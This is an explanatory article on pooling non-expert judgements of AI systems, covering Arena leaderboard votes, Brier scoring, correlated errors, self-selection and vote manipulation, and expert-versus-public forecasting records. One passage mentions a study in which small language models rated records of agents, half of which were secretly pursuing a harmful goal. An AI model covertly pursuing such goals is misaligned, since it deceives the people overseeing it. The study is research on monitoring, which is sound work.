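# Pooling Non-Expert Judgements of AI Systems, and How Self-Selection Distorts Them

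## Kinds of judgement, and why averaging helps

Pooling combines many people's judgements into one by a stated rule, such as a mean, a median or a majority vote. Much of what the public hears about AI systems comes from pooling the judgements of non-experts, people with no professional knowledge of AI and no proven record as forecasters. They answer surveys about the future of AI, enter probabilities on forecasting sites, press the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply and vote on leaderboards.

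Arena is one such leaderboard. Visitors to the website type a request, read replies from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. Arena then fits a rating to each model, so that the gap between two ratings gives the chance that a voter prefers one model to the other. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon entered the overall table in first place with 1526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes. An older Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, came second with 1522 ± 5 points from 20,779 votes. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly round-up of the table, counted the two as tied. That seems right, because on the usual Elo scale a four-point lead means that voters would pick Carbon about 50.6% of the time.

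AI companies pay for numbers of this kind. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major laboratory uses the site and that its paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue. Google models took the top three places on 22 November, and 杨 (2026) presented the result in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* as a change in the performance ranking of the leading models. The week before, IT之家 had warned readers that the table reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability. Whether votes can support a claim about performance depends on what the voters had to judge.

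### Forecasts, checkable answers and preferences

A forecast is a judgement about something that nobody can look up yet, such as the score the best model will reach on a test by 31 December. Its resolution is the later, publicly checkable outcome against which anyone can mark the forecast, in this case the score that the test's organisers publish in January.

Other questions already have an answer, such as whether a chatbot got a date right or whether an agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools) broke its instructions. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had judges rate 50 records of agents at work for suspicious behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10. In 25 of the records, the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. The researchers knew which ones, so they could score every rating immediately.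 Their judges were small language models, though a company could give human reviewers the same task. The same models also forecast 44 results of the 2026 football World Cup before each round was played, and the researchers had to wait for the results to score those forecasts.

Some checkable judgements are less clear-cut because the "right" answer is itself a judgement. In another task from that study, the models had to say whether each of 100 conference papers deserved acceptance, and their answers were checked against the human reviewers' verdicts. Much AI output is labelled the same way, with a reply counted as harmful because a panel of specialists decided that it was. A crowd that disagrees with the panel has failed to predict the panel's decision, but it is not always wrong about the reply.

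The only right answer to a question of preference is what some population prefers, and the person asking has to name that population, such as all adults in a country or the paying users of one product. Arena's voters can be "wrong" only in the sense that their preferences differ from those of the population someone wants to know about. A single vote can also be read as either a preference or a judgement of correctness. If a voter picks a charming but wrong answer to a sum over a curt but correct one, the vote is a valid preference but a bad judgement of correctness. Rankings also depend on the task. In the week when Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall table, it came fourth for front-end web programming, 70 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

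For anyone relying on a pooled number, the main practical difference is that forecasts and checkable judgements can eventually be scored for accuracy. A crowd made up mostly of enthusiasts may still predict well, and if it does, its record will show it. Preferences can't be scored this way, so how far to trust a pooled preference depends entirely on who voted.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts and checkable judgements given as probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. If someone gives a 70% chance that a model will score above 90 points on some test by December, their score on that question is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if a model does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does.

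Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes, so 0.25 is a useful baseline. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. On 94 questions whose outcomes the models could not have seen in training, the plain average of the 15 scored 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time. Manifold's own closing prices scored 0.098 on a larger set of 208 questions, although closing prices reflect news up to the last moment.

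The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say they are certain it is true, they can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

### What averaging cancels

Three people estimate the score that the best model will reach on a 100-point test. They say 40, 60 and 80, and the score turns out to be 73. Their mean is 60, which is 13 points too low, so its squared error is 169. The individual estimates are off by 33, 13 and 7 points, so their squared errors are 1089, 169 and 49, with an average of 435.7. The mean's squared error is much lower than that average, and the difference equals the variance of the three estimates, which is their average squared distance from their mean: (400 + 0 + 400) / 3 = 266.7.

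squared error of the mean = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

169 = 435.7 − 266.7

This holds for any set of numbers. Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group mean, plus the difference between the group mean and the truth. Squaring that sum and averaging over people gives the average of each squared difference plus a cross term, which is zero because differences from a mean always add up to zero.

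A variance cannot be negative, so the mean's squared error can never exceed the members' average squared error. Writers on crowds call this the diversity prediction theorem. An individual can still be closer than the group, as the person who said 80 was. The theorem also does not imply that the group's error is small, since it would hold just as well for three people who typed numbers at random.

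The theorem also gives less support to diversity than its name suggests. If 40 and 80 are changed to 20 and 100, the variance rises from 266.7 to 1066.7, but the mean is still 60 and still 13 points off, because the average individual error also rises by 800. Douven points out that nobody can vary one of the three quantities while holding the other two fixed, so the identity cannot show that a more varied crowd would be more accurate. He cites forecasting data from Reia and Fontanari in which a wider spread went with a larger collective error. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested the theorem and two other statistical explanations on a database of expert forecasts and found support for none of them.

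Averaging helps when the errors fall on both sides of the truth. If the three people had said 40, 50 and 60, all too low, their mean of 50 would miss by 23 points, the same as their average individual miss. Averaging would not have reduced their error, measured as plain distance from the truth.

### Errors that people share

How much a larger crowd helps depends on how far its members go wrong together. Take n people whose errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of s, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors: across many questions, how strongly one person's overestimate goes with another's. For now assume that nobody leans high or low in general. The variance of the sum of their errors is then ns² from the individuals plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs, and division by n² gives the variance of the mean:

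s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as more people join. With s = 20 points and r = 0.3, averaging a hundred people's judgements leaves a spread of √(400 × 0.307), or about 11 points. If their errors were independent, the spread would be 2 points.

| People | Spread if errors are independent | Spread if r = 0.3 | Independent people who would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
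| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 11.0 | 3.3 |

The last column is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), the effective number of judges. With r = 0.3, it stays below 3.33 however many people take part, and most of the benefit comes from the first ten. The value 0.3 is only an illustration, but non-experts' errors about AI probably do correlate, because they read the same headlines and try the same few products.

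Language models are an extreme case. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity, then averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model. Across questions, the errors of two copies correlated at 0.906. At that correlation, 30 copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging 30 copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7%. Answers from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 different models would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. The same arithmetic applies to human crowds, but with different numbers, because people are surely less alike than copies of one program.

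*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) works out when a weighted average of judgements has a smaller expected squared error than one panel member picked at random, allowing for bias and correlation. In that analysis, the most useful judge to add to a panel is the one whose judgements differ most from the others', so a less skilled person can be the better choice.

A bias that everybody shares is worse, because averaging does not shrink it at all. If people overestimate by b points on average, the expected squared error of their mean is b² plus the variance above. With b = 10 and the earlier figures, the mean of a hundred judgements has a typical error of 14.9 points, and the mean of a million has one of 14.8. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same with 15 models. All of them were biased in the same direction on average, and pooling them left the average bias unchanged,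 whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four.

A general bias and a shared mistake about one question are indistinguishable on that question alone, because both centre the crowd on the wrong value. Checking the crowd's answers to many questions with known answers separates the two. When Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected their models on such questions, the general bias disappeared but the errors specific to each question remained. A crowd's track record can therefore be used to correct its habitual optimism, but not its misunderstandings of particular questions.

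Averaging can help even when judgements are biased. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people made systematically biased sports predictions. They found that the crowd was not especially accurate but still did better than its individual members.

The margins of error in Arena's table behave like the part of the formula that shrinks as votes are added. Argon had almost five times as many votes as Carbon and half the margin of error, which is about what we would expect if the votes were independent. These margins would be the same even if all the voters shared a taste that the wider public does not.

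### Condorcet's theorem and Galton's ox

For yes-or-no questions, the classic result is the jury theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. It assumes that all voters have the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that they err independently. As the group grows, the majority then becomes more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. This second case is a real risk with AI output, because a fluent false reply may well fool most of its readers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extended the theorem to numerical estimates pooled by the median, and they call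 its assumptions "very unrealistic". Unequal skill is the lesser problem, because people in a large group need only be competent on average. Independence is harder to secure. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that real voters often violate it, and that social influence can amplify their shared errors.

Galton's ox is the standard example of averaging working well for numerical estimates. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a competition at an English livestock show to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and corrected several slips in the published figures. The corrected mean of the 787 usable entries was 1197 pounds and the median was 1208, and the ox weighed 1197. Individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If errors of that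 size were unbiased and independent, the mean of 787 guesses would be uncertain by only about 2 pounds, so the result matches what the formula gives when r and b are both near zero. Conditions were unusually favourable, because a sixpenny fee kept jokers away and a prize rewarded care. Self-selection also helped, since the entrants included butchers and farmers, some of them highly expert, so this was hardly a crowd of non-experts.

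Less famous crowds have done worse. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) lists three experiments in which people estimated the number of candies in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The crowd means were off by 16.5%, 1.8% and 28.4%, and the best individual guesses by 0.9%, 0.4% and 2%, though nobody knew beforehand who the best guessers would be. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020), which reports experiments on the same three tasks, concludes that crowds have a reputation for high accuracy because people pay selective attention to the successes. That goes rather far if applied to all pooling, but it's a fair reason not to treat the ox as typical.

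### Self-selection, strategic participation and manipulation

Self-selection distorts pooled judgements when the people who choose to take part differ from those who don't. Arena lets anyone sign up for free, chat and vote. Suppose programmers sign up far more often than teachers. Even if everyone votes honestly, the table will exaggerate how much the general public would like a model that writes good code. In the formula, this kind of self-selection adds a shared bias. It may also raise r, because people who join for similar reasons tend to make similar mistakes. Checking individual votes would not reveal the problem, because there is nothing wrong with any of them.

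Strategic participation means taking part, staying out or adjusting one's answers in order to gain something, within the rules. For example, a forecasting contest on AI progress might have ten unrelated questions and a single prize for the best Brier score. A contestant who thinks each outcome is 70% likely gets the best score on average by answering 70%. But an honest entry will rarely come first in a field of several hundred, while answering 100% on all ten questions gives a nearly 3% chance of a perfect score. Contestants who gamble this way make the pooled forecast overconfident, even though they only want the prize and don't mean to mislead anybody.

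Manipulation is the use of false votes, false identities or false answers to move the pooled result on purpose. For example, a company's employees could open hundreds of Arena accounts, learn to recognise their own model by its style and vote for it every time. One person with one genuine account can also manipulate a result, though usually by less. If ten panellists average their estimates, and one of them believes 60 but says 100 because the others seem too low, the mean rises by 4 points. Dietrich and List show that anyone who disagrees with an average can move it towards their real opinion by exaggerating, but that this doesn't work with the median on a single question. A few hundred invented panellists could still move the median.

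## Whether to ask non-experts: their record against experts

Once outcomes are known, researchers can compare non-experts' forecasts with those of domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts work in the field a question is about. Superforecasters were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and most do not specialise in AI. Several surveys have collected views about AI from all three groups, but researchers have scored few of those forecasts against outcomes, and most of the scored questions were unrelated to AI.

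### How far behind the public came

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which were about AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Institute also had forecasts from a sample of educated members of the public.

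The public's accuracy score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, a gap equal to that between the middle of a group and its 3rd percentile. Superforecasters and domain experts were similarly accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The 1.82 figure could describe either a typical member of the public or the public's median forecast, and the difference matters to anyone who intends to pool answers. The Institute puts it under a heading about individual forecasters, which suggests a typical member, but does not say so. Among the tournament's participants, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. If 1.82 is an individual figure and pooling would help the public as much as it helped the participants, a pooled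 public would be about 0.8 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 21st percentile. It might do better than that, because inexperienced forecasters probably make more scattered errors and averaging removes scatter. If 1.82 is already the pooled figure, the combined forecast of educated non-experts did worse than about 97% of individual participants. The participants' pooled forecast would be ahead of the public's by about 1.8 standard deviations in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

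Forecasting tournaments in other fields also suggest that pooling does not make up for a lack of skill. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' pooled forecasts and 0.195, about a third worse, for those of regular forecasters. The regular forecasters had volunteered because forecasting interested them, so the general public may well be further behind. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Atanasov (2023) points to later work in which the skill of a crowd's members may matter more to its accuracy than how the organiser asks them or combines their answers.

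Doing better than the public is a weak test, though. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. There was weak evidence that the participants' pooled median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. For a slow-changing quantity, it makes sense to extend the trend first and then consider what a panel of any kind would add.

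### Experts were less wrong about AI

Both groups underestimated how well AI systems would perform. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
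|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances that each group gave to a result at least that good, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions, because results should land in the upper half of its expected range as often as in the lower half. By that standard, the experts' 24.6% is too low and the superforecasters' 9.7% is much too low. But the four results are hardly independent tests, since they all reflect the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models.

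The obvious explanation for the experts' lead is that they know more about AI. Another is that specialists expect fast progress in whatever field they work in, and AI happened to progress fast. The tournament's climate questions fit the second explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, and were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate technology. Two subjects are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the choice of questions can determine which group looks more skilled.

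The Institute gives no such probabilities for the public. Its 1.82 figure covers all 38 questions, so the educated non-experts may have done better or worse than that on AI.

### Where the public and experts differ now

The Institute has a larger collection of forecasts about AI, but the outcomes of most are not yet known. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the first results of a monthly survey (LEAP) that began in June 2025. The panel has more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been keen participants in earlier research. In the first three rounds, the public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. In the other 9% (the figures are rounded), the two were statistically indistinguishable.

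Some of the gaps between expert and public forecasts are wide. Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The median expert expected that share to reach 20% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 12%. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. The median expert also expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 25% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the median member of the public expected 15%.

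These are differences of opinion, and the outcomes that would show who was right are not yet known. The 71% figure is how often the public expected less than experts did. Many of LEAP's questions are about how AI will spread through the economy, which can lag well behind what the systems can do. If experts are as wrong about adoption as the tournament's experts were about green hydrogen, the public's forecasts will turn out to have been closer.

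One question in LEAP's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, is close to resolution. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts in the first two columns of figures below. The last column is simple arithmetic.

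| Group | Best time by the end of 2026 | Year when a model reaches 8 hours | Doublings needed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 1.4 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 1.2 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.2 |

The three groups almost agree about 2026 but are nine years apart on the second question. The public's two medians also imply an abrupt slowdown. The public expected one doubling, from 1.5 to 3 hours, within about eight months, but expected the next 1.4 doublings to take more than ten years. Such a slowdown is possible, and the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other. But a simpler explanation is that many respondents guessed each answer separately, without working out the growth rate between them.

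On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question is about the best result by the end of December, which can't be lower than this unless METR revises the figure, so the public's median is already too low. It will still be the closest of the three if the best result stays at 3 hours 6 minutes, and the experts' median will be closer than the public's only if the record passes 3 hours 12 minutes.

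The groups also differ in how much they have changed their minds. In two rounds nine months apart, LEAP participants rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 stands for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average answer of superforecasters who took part in both rounds rose from 7.50 to 7.89, that of experts from 7.86 to 8.06, and that of the public from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank by about half, while the gap between the public and experts widened slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most individual answers moved by no more than one point.

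### Agreement about the economy, disagreement about policy

Experts and non-experts disagree much less about the economy as a whole. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of about 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict. The median respondents also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, to decline slightly, about as much as demographic change would suggest. Differences between the groups were small compared with the differences within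 them.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence of accuracy, since all five groups could share the same mistake. The survey also asked for forecasts under a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that scenario, economists put annual growth at 3.5% and expected labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and their answers varied much more. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. People who build AI systems have no obvious advantage in judging those economic effects, so AI specialists are not automatically the right experts to ask about jobs or growth.

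The economists and the public disagreed on policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee, whereas the public favoured broad measures like the last two as well as targeted ones. Later outcomes cannot show which group was right, because people who agree about what a job guarantee would do can still disagree about whether they want one. If a pooled number is meant to show what the public wants from AI policy, economists' answers cannot replace the public's, however well economists forecast.

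Some survey questions ask for both a prediction and a value judgement. In LEAP's eighth round, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Similar shares of the public (66.7%) and experts (68.4%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful personal relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. Answers depend on what each respondent considers "positive" or "meaningful", so the public's lower figure on overall impact is not necessarily a forecasting error.

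### The public's median on questions about other things

*ForecastBench*, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasters with people, has scores for the public's pooled forecast. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting sites, and five are collections of data, such as records of armed conflict and protest, economic statistics and share prices. A typical question asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Very little of this is about AI, so the test measures how well the public forecasts in general.

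*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which superforecasters and members of the public with little or no forecasting experience answered 200 forecasting questions. Each person answered 20 chosen at random, and the researchers took each group's median answer to each question. The best AI models of 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, only roughly matched the public's median, even with access to news. The superforecasters' median was significantly better than the best model. The pooled public therefore did respectably for the time, though it ranked behind the superforecasters.

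By October 2025 the public's median had dropped from second place on the ForecastBench leaderboard to 22nd, because better AI systems had overtaken it. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. One system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above that median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Institute had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and relied on a statistical extrapolation, which it said grows less reliable over time. It planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026.

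Not everyone accepts that AI systems have caught up with the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059. It added that three of the four Google DeepMind models that had ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March had dropped below them by April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, and its figures are older than the July results. Entrants are given the current market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that as of 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, human or AI, had beaten that price once he allowed for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. For a question that already has an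 active market, copying the price is therefore the first thing to try, whether the alternative is a crowd or an AI system.

Evidence from outside ForecastBench also favours AI systems. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times reported that other AI systems came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. The dispute is over whether AI matches superforecasters, whose forecasts were more accurate than the public's median from the start. Someone who only wants an accurate probability for an ordinary world event now has better and quicker options than a public survey.

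Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports when LEAP's panel had expected AI to beat the superforecasters' 2024 benchmark. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Beating the benchmark is harder than matching it, so the question is still open. If the July results hold up, all three medians look too late, the public's by the most.

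Larger and more committed crowds have a better record than the public samples described so far. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occurred. But the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A crowd can also match event rates without being very informative, for example by giving every question of one type the average probability for that type. And people on these platforms have chosen to spend their time forecasting, so their record doesn't show how accurate a survey of the general public would be.

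### Comparisons that nobody has scored

None of these studies compares the accuracy of the public's pooled forecast with that of experts on the same AI questions, which is what someone building a public forecast of AI would most want to know. The 2022 tournament gives the public a single score across all subjects, and ForecastBench has few questions about AI. LEAP asks both the public and experts about AI, and its questions with a deadline at the end of 2026 could provide some of the first comparisons.

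No one has scored a mixed panel either. In Davis-Stober and colleagues' analysis, the most useful newcomer to a group is the one whose judgements differ most from the others', which is a reason to add non-experts to a group of experts. But the public usually expects less AI progress than experts do, and the experts in the 2022 tournament themselves expected too little. If the best METR result at the end of 2026 were 5 hours, the experts' median of 3.4 hours would be 1.6 hours too low, and an equal mix of the experts' and the public's medians would be 1.8 hours too low. The mix would do better than the experts alone only if the result were below 3.3 hours. Adding the public could well help with forecasts of adoption, where experts may be expecting too much.

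It is also unclear why non-experts do worse. They may lack knowledge of the subject, practice in turning a belief into a probability, or a reason to spend twenty minutes on a question. An organiser could provide background reading, training or payment, but these comparisons do not show which would make non-experts do as well as experts.

Most of the scored questions are about whether something will happen, but policymakers more often need to know what will happen if they act. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. ForecastBench includes paired questions about two events together, but none were among the 200 questions that people answered. Economists and the public have both predicted how a job guarantee would affect growth, but nobody can score those predictions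 unless a government introduces one, and even then nobody would know what growth would have been without it.

A good short-term forecasting record may not help at all in judging distant risks. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates, so their record gives no reason to prefer high estimates or low ones. Likewise, a public sample's accuracy about next year's benchmarks would give no reason to favour its estimates of risks by the end of the century.

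## Wording the question and collecting the answers

A pooled answer can be interpreted only if everyone answered the same question. If some panelists read the question one way and the rest another, their average is not an answer to either version, and a larger panel only makes that average more precise. LEAP, the panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, ran into this problem in its first round.

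### LEAP's "rapid progress" question

LEAP described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" one, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms every freelance programmer. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for the world around them.

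*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* first reported the experts' 23% average for the "rapid" scenario as the chance that the world would most closely match it. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* likewise presented the result as the chance experts gave to technology leaders' timelines.

But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 52% of the vote may be a nine-in-ten favourite. The blogger titotal worked through the difference with an imaginary panellist who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. This person expects the panel to be fallible. If progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so, and if it is not, there is a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid" anyway. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then

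0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

or about 36%. A panel that errs 10% of the time in either direction would give 28%. Both figures exceed 23% because someone who thinks rapid progress unlikely sees more opportunities for the panel to announce it wrongly than to miss it.

LEAP instead asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid". Suppose the same person expects 90% of them to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The share will be near one of those two numbers, but LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is again 36%. If LEAP scored answers by plain distance from the outcome, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two.

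| Question | Best answer for someone who believes 23% |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to say "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will say "rapid", scored by squared error? | 36% |
| The same, scored by plain distance | 20% |

Suppose a panellist held these views of the panel, understood the question and answered 23%. That panellist would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, since 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.043 = 0.23. The same answer from someone who misread the question and gave a personal probability would mean a belief of 23%. The published average may mix both kinds of answer in unknown proportions.

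Misreading was probably common. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and it didn't end with a reminder of what panellists had to predict. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said that he had misread it. LEAP's own researchers asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, but described the answer in a footnote as the probability that the panel would choose that scenario, and in the main text as the probability that the scenario would happen. titotal concludes that nobody can now tell which question panellists were answering, and that seems right.

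People also disagreed about what the scenarios meant. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, put the chance of AI reaching even the "slow" scenario by 2030 well below 0.1%. Others told the researchers that AI had already reached it in 2025. If AI had stopped improving that year, both would have had to choose "slow", Bouchard because there was no slower option and the others because they thought AI was already there.

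### Asking people what others will say

LEAP's question asked for a meta-prediction, a person's prediction of what other people will answer. The Forecasting Research Institute chose this format partly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the researchers can count the panel's votes, score the forecasts against them and reward accuracy. The other reason was that a meta-prediction can separate a person's own view from the group's. Ezra Karger of the Institute gave the example of a stubborn panellist who will vote "rapid" whatever happens, but who can still give an informative forecast of how the other panellists will vote.

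titotal accepted that researchers need some questions they can score, but replied that one number cannot separate the two views. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is an even bet, or from someone who expects the panel's verdict to be random. The Institute also argued that the error had little effect on its five main findings. That is a fair point, since this was one of 18 questions, though it was also the one closest to what most readers want to know.

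The Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The text now matches the question, but rewording the result cannot recover what the experts believed about AI.

titotal's remedy is to ask several short questions. The first asks how likely the respondent thinks each scenario is. Others ask how likely each is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel would agree with the respondent if progress really were rapid. Researchers can score the later answers and still report the first as a belief. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, took a similar approach with 67 experts on whether computers will ever have subjective experience. They asked for the experts' own forecasts of when this would happen and, separately, for forecasts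 of their peers' answers.

LEAP has since used a clearer question, about a single event with a yes-or-no outcome. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, so "an 80% chance of AGI" would be a loose summary of the experts' median answer. Meta-predictions are also useful on embarrassing subjects, where people may be franker about what others think than about their own opinion, and some pooling rules use them to choose between answers.

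### Getting everyone to read the same question

A forecasting question needs an outcome that somebody can check. "Will AI be good at mathematics by 2030?" would leave each respondent to decide what "good" means. LEAP asked instead for the highest percentage that any AI model would score by stated dates on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A complete question specifies the quantity, the date, the publisher whose figure will count, and what happens if that publisher stops reporting it.

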